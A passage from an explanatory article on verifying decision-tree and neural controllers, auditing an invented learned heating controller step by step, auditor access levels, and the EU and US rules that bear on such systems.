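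Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari's Pong, so they also could verify only a property of the outputs of the 769-node tree that played it. They measured how far the features could change before the tree chose a different action, which took under three seconds for each of five states. For a neural network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

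Kohler and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about interpretability from such comparisons, because the software for trees is very different from the software for networks. In their test, they generated 500 random queries per environment, each asking whether any state in a certain range could lead to an action in a certain range. They reported times only for queries where the answer was no, because that answer proves safety. Among the small neural networks they timed, verification time rose steeply with network size. They timed no trees, so the test doesn't show that trees are faster.

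### Verified trees for heating a building

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, built decision-tree controllers for a simulated five-zone building in Pittsburgh and Tucson. Every 15 minutes, the trees choose temperature settings based on the room temperature, the weather and the number of people present. They have 1,199 and 3,291 nodes, far too many to read comfortably.

The team checked each leaf against two rules. If the room is too cold, the setting must be above the room's current temperature, and if it is too warm, the setting must be below. The Pittsburgh tree passed, but 88 leaves in the Tucson tree broke the rule for cold rooms. The program corrected them by setting them to the middle of the comfort range.

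After this correction, An and colleagues describe the two rules as fully guaranteed. The guarantee covers only the direction of the setting, so it doesn't show that the room ever becomes comfortable. It may also not cover every leaf, because the printed algorithm checks a leaf only if its whole region is outside the comfort range, which starts at 20 °C in winter. A leaf covering 18 to 21 °C would go unchecked, although the paper's description of the algorithm suggests a broader test.

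The team used a model learned from the building's records to estimate how often a comfortable room would still be comfortable one step later. The estimates were 94.6% for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson. The team argues that checking one step ahead is equivalent to checking any number of steps. That would be true if every state passed, as in the three-leaf proof, but at 95% the failures accumulate. If each step had an independent 5% chance of failure, a room would stay comfortable throughout an eight-hour day only about one day in five. The real figure could be much better because successive steps are not independent, but it can't be determined from these estimates.

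### Verifying neural controllers

Verification tools can also prove properties of neural networks. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex for networks with 300 units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and used it to prove limits on the networks' outputs. Newer verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can handle some image networks with millions of weights, usually to prove robustness, meaning that small changes to a picture don't change its label. Both kinds of proof cover only the network's outputs, so an aircraft could still crash if a verified network's advice comes too late.

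Proofs about the loop exist for smaller control problems. Another team had already verified a neural controller for the quadrotor task in the table above, but they had to divide the starting states into 16 parts. Each part took 10 to 59 minutes, or roughly 3 to 16 hours in total if run one after another. The proof for the tree took minutes and didn't require dividing the starting states, though the tree is only a copy of that network, and the two proofs used different software.

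Networks also have an advantage over trees in this kind of proof. Schilling and colleagues explain that a network typically gives similar actions in similar states, so a region of states tends to stay together. A tree can give opposite actions on the two sides of a boundary, so the verifier must split the region and follow the pieces separately.

Some verification methods work for both neural and tree-based controllers. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* adapts a technique first developed for neural controllers to controllers that combine many trees. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a neural controller into a soft decision tree with exactly the same outputs, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network, unlike a proof about a distilled copy. Soft trees are hard for people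 to read, but this doesn't prevent automated verification.

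## Carrying out an audit

Suppose a manufacturer wants to install a learned heating controller in a thousand houses with heated floors and asks an auditor to examine it first. Every half hour, the controller sets the heat pump's output to between 0 and 6 kW. A computer fitted the controller's rule to records from an older thermostat. The example is invented, but most of the controller's faults resemble ones from earlier sections.

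*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for companies to audit their own AI products before launch. The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm, record who built each part and how it might fail, and collect the documents. They then test the product, compare the results with the requirements, and agree on repairs with the engineers. The company may also decide to abandon the product.

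The eight steps below adapt this procedure to a readable controller in a feedback loop. Steps marked "synthesis" combine findings from earlier sections. Nobody has tested all eight steps together.

| Step | Input | Evidence produced | Fault it can catch | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw the loop and state the requirements | Product plans, interviews | Diagram, requirements, list of possible failures | An influence or a danger that nobody had considered | Raji and colleagues |
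| 2. Trace each feature to its sensor or model | Code, wiring plans, training data | Source, delay and error rate of each feature | A feature that doesn't measure what it is named for | Raji and colleagues, extended to single features |
| 3. Record the expected signs, then read the rule | List of features, then the weights | Dated predictions beside the real weights | A weight with the wrong sign | Synthesis |
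| 4. Probe unusual states | Rule, list of failures | Output in each state | A dangerous response to rare weather or a broken sensor | Raji and colleagues |
| 5. Simulate the loop with delays and faults | Rule, model of the house | Temperatures over time | Swings and overshooting | Synthesis |
| 6. Deploy to a limited share of houses | Two groups of houses drawn by lot | Differences in temperature and electricity use | An effect missing from the simulation | Synthesis |
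| 7. Log decisions | Controllers in operation | Inputs, outputs, model version, overrides | A running model that differs from the audited one | Synthesis, with the history file of Raji and colleagues |
| 8. Repeat after every retraining | New weights, old audit file | List of changes, new results for steps 3 to 5 | A new fault, or an old one that has returned | Synthesis |

### Requirements and features

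The auditor's diagram runs from the room thermometer to the controller, the heat pump, the floor and back to the room. Heat takes two hours to pass through the floor. Residents also belong in the diagram, because they can open a window or plug in a fan heater. The auditor and the manufacturer agree on four requirements:

- A: In ordinary winter weather, the room stays within 1 °C of its 20 °C target.
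- B: If it is freezing outside and the room is below 12 °C, the pump supplies at least 4 kW.
- C: The pump supplies no heat to a room above 23 °C.
- D: B and C still hold if the outdoor sensor fails. (A mechanical cut-off protects against a failed room thermometer.)

Raji and colleagues recommend compiling the list of failures with failure modes and effects analysis, a method from aerospace in which engineers search a design for everything that could foreseeably go wrong. The auditors then rank the risks by likelihood and severity, and test the worst first.

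The controller has four features: room temperature, outdoor temperature, sunlight, and whether a window is open. The auditor traces them and finds two problems. The room thermometer sends its readings by Wi-Fi, and when the connection drops, the software reuses an old reading without reporting it. The window feature comes from a neural network connected to a camera. When the auditor tests the network on 100 pictures of closed windows with the curtains drawn back, it detects an open window in 30 of them.

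### Reading and probing the rule

Before seeing the weights, the auditor writes down that a warmer room, warmer weather, more sun and an open window should each reduce the heating. The order matters because it is easy to think of a justification for a weight after seeing it. Then the auditor reads the rule:

heat in kW = 4 + 3 × (20 − room temperature) − 0.2 × (outdoor temperature) + 0.4 × (sunlight in hundreds of watts per square metre) − 3 × (window open)

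The weight on sunlight is positive, the opposite of what the auditor expected. A suppressor variable can correctly have an unexpected sign, so the auditor looks for the cause before calling it a fault. The old thermostat turned up the heating at eight every morning, when the sun was rising. The new rule doesn't have the time as an input, so the fit used sunlight as a substitute. When the engineers forbid a positive weight and fit the rule again, the sunlight weight drops to zero and the other weights hardly change.

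The engineers then check unusual states. With the room at 12 °C, −5 °C outside and the window closed, the formula gives 4 + 24 + 1 = 29, so the pump runs at its maximum of 6 kW. If the outdoor sensor breaks and reports −100 °C, the outdoor term adds 20 kW and the pump keeps heating until the room reaches 28 °C. This violates requirements C and D. The engineers make the software treat any outdoor reading below −20 °C as −20 °C, and any above 40 °C as 40 °C. The highest possible output for a room at 23 °C is then 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so the pump stays off. A weighted sum is highest at the limits of its features, so this one calculation covers every combination of readings.

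The auditor can also calculate how much the camera's mistakes affect the room temperature. The house loses 4 − 0.2 × (outdoor temperature) kW, which is what the rule supplies when the room is at 20 °C and the window is closed. If the camera wrongly reports an open window, the rule subtracts 3 kW and the room settles at 19 °C, the lowest temperature that requirement A allows. The manufacturer replaces the camera with a magnetic switch on the window frame.

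### Simulating the loop

In the simulation, each kilowatt beyond what the house loses warms the room by 0.1 °C per half hour, once it has passed through the floor. If the weight on room temperature is k kilowatts per degree and the total delay is d half-hours, the room settles only if

0.1 × k < 2 × sin(π / (4d + 2))

The two-hour delay in the floor makes d equal to 4 and the right-hand side 0.347. The rule has k = 3, so the left-hand side is 0.3 and the room temperature settles, though slowly. If the Wi-Fi connection also makes the reading an hour old, d rises to 6, the right-hand side falls to 0.241, and the temperature no longer settles. When it is 5 °C outside, the swings grow until the pump's limits contain them, and the temperature then cycles between about 18.6 and 21.4 °C every 13 hours.

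Reducing k to 2 would stop the swings. But when the auditor repeats step 4 with the new weight, they find that a broken outdoor sensor can cause the room to heat to 24 °C, so the change that fixes requirement A violates requirement C. It is better to keep the original weight and connect the thermometer by cable.

### Real houses, logs and retraining

The manufacturer now installs the controller in 50 houses chosen at random, while 50 others keep the old thermostat for the winter. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommended a similar comparison for hospitals. Without the second group, a drop in heating use caused by a mild winter would look like a saving from the controller.

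Suppose the heat pumps in the first group use 10% less electricity, but the houses' total use is the same as in the second group. The residents may have bought fan heaters because the floor is no longer warm at eight in the morning. A simulation would have shown this only if someone had thought to include it. The comparison is also fairly imprecise. If electricity use varies between houses with a standard deviation of 25%, the margin of error with 50 houses in each group is about 10 percentage points, so the true saving at the pump could be anywhere from about 0 to 20%. Halving that margin would take 200 houses in each group.

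For every decision, the software logs the inputs as the controller received them, the output, the version of the rule, and any change the resident made. The auditor can run the logged inputs through the audited formula and compare the results with the logged outputs. If they don't match, the houses are running something else. Outsiders cannot do this check on X's feed ranker. The logs go into what Raji and colleagues call a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry. The file collects documents from the whole development process so that someone can later reconstruct why the engineers made each decision.

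A retrained rule needs new audits of its weights, its unusual states and its behaviour in the simulation. Its training data also need checking, because the new controller may have reduced the variation in room temperature. If the standard deviation was 1.5 °C under the old thermostat and only 0.3 °C under the new controller, the same number of new records gives an estimate of the room's effect that is about five times as uncertain. Records from the 50 comparison houses help because the new controller has not influenced them.

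### How much access an auditor needs

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the interests of the company they audit. Outside auditors are more independent but usually see less.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only run the system and look at its outputs. *White-box* access adds the weights and internal calculations, and *grey-box* access adds only some of the weights and calculations. *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

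Their main objection to black-box audits is that a limited number of queries can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that outputs are concrete evidence of what a system does, regardless of its internals, and examines when an audit needs more. The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

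Black-box access to the heating rule is almost as good as white-box access. An auditor who knows that the rule is a weighted sum of three features can calculate the constant and all three weights from four well-chosen queries. But no number of queries to the rule would reveal the camera's training pictures, the reused thermometer readings or the old eight o'clock schedule. Outside-the-box access therefore matters much more than access to the weights for a component this simple, though an auditor may need both for a large neural network. Casper and colleagues want audit reports to disclose what access the auditors had, because a clean result means little without that information.

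### What the rules require

As of October 2026, none of the following rules requires a readable model:

| Rule | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Outputs that users can interpret, and instructions stating accuracy and limitations |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Same dates | People who can understand, override and stop the system |
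| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Same dates | Accuracy, robustness and security, and measures against feedback loops |
| US law on refusing credit | In force | Specific reasons for each refusal |
| US guidance on bank models | Issued in April 2026, not enforceable | Testing, independent criticism, monitoring and documentation |
| EU aviation rules | In development | Rules that take the AI Act's requirements into account |

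The three articles of the AI Act apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. They will apply first to listed uses such as credit scoring, and later to safety components of regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change.

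These articles probably won't apply to most heating controllers. Under the amended act, a system used solely for efficiency, convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller whose failure could leave a frail resident in a freezing house might therefore be a safety component. Even then, it is high-risk only if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. AI in machinery will come under separate rules, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, but those rules must reflect the same requirements and apply by August 2028.

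"Feedback loop" has a narrower meaning in Article 15 than in engineering. The article requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This would clearly cover patrol software that keeps learning from the arrests its own patrols produce, but not the swinging room temperature, because that controller's weights stay fixed. If a high-risk controller had that fault, it would instead come under the article's general requirement to withstand errors and faults in the system and its surroundings, which calls for tests such as step 5.

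*Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from aai-institute, recommends ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024 for evaluating the robustness of AI systems, and the ISO/IEC TR 24029 series for neural networks. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists documented error rates and reports of tests under difficult conditions as evidence of compliance with Article 15. A neural network can meet all of these standards and supply this evidence.

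In aviation, the European Commission must take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, also asks for evidence about training and testing, and for suitable explanations, in its guidance on machine learning.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons for the rejection. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving these reasons. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the law still applies. A lender with a scorecard can read the reasons off the points an applicant lost, while one with a neural network has to derive them another way, such as by feature attribution, and the result may depend on the method.

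The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It asks for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get a model changed. It mentions measures of interpretability only as one way of checking a model's design, alongside comparison with other models. Rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it doesn't count as a model, but a scorecard fitted to data probably does, even if it is short.

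The guidance also recommends comparing predictions with outcomes. The bank whose predictions cause half of its own defaults would pass that check perfectly.

### Are readable rules easier to game?

A resident who knows the heating rule can hang a wet cloth over the thermometer and get another 3 kW of heat for each degree the reading falls. A more serious problem is that borrowers who know a scorecard can change whatever earns the most points.

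Hiding the rule gives only partial protection. The resident could discover the trick with the cloth without seeing any of the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on closed language models were first found on open models and then tried on the closed ones. Secrecy also favours people who can make many attempts, such as professional fraudsters, over an applicant who applies for one loan.

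Some responses to a published rule are harmless. A borrower who pays off a debt to gain points may also become less likely to default, so the score stays accurate, but opening another credit line just for the points probably doesn't reduce the risk. With a readable model, an auditor can identify which features people could change without changing the outcome the model is meant to predict, then have those features removed or verified.

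The objection is strongest for fraud detection. A fraudster who learned that the account fraud scorecard flags widely shared internet addresses could use more addresses. A company has good reason to keep such a scorecard from the public but can still show it to an auditor. If the company publishes a rule, it should repeat the audit once people have had time to adapt.

### Protecting trade secrets

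Developers also object that a readable model is easy to steal. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection for audits. Software can let auditors run their own analyses on a model without copying its weights. Auditors can work at the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts can require confidentiality and prohibit conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire from one another.

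The first two protections suit a large network better than a short rule, because a person can memorise the heating rule's four numbers but not a billion weights. That leaves contracts to protect the rule. However, a competitor who bought one of these controllers could recover the numbers from a few queries, so keeping them from auditors protects very little. The records used to fit the rule are harder to copy and probably worth more.

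Secrecy is a greater obstacle when one company's component depends on another's, as the heating rule did on the camera network. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker of the whole system needs in order to comply. Under the US guidance, a bank whose vendor withholds its code should still understand the model's design and monitor its results.

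The dispute over COMPAS shows why a confidentiality agreement can be a reasonable compromise. An auditor who signed one could check whether race is among the inputs and publish the answer without revealing the formula to competitors.
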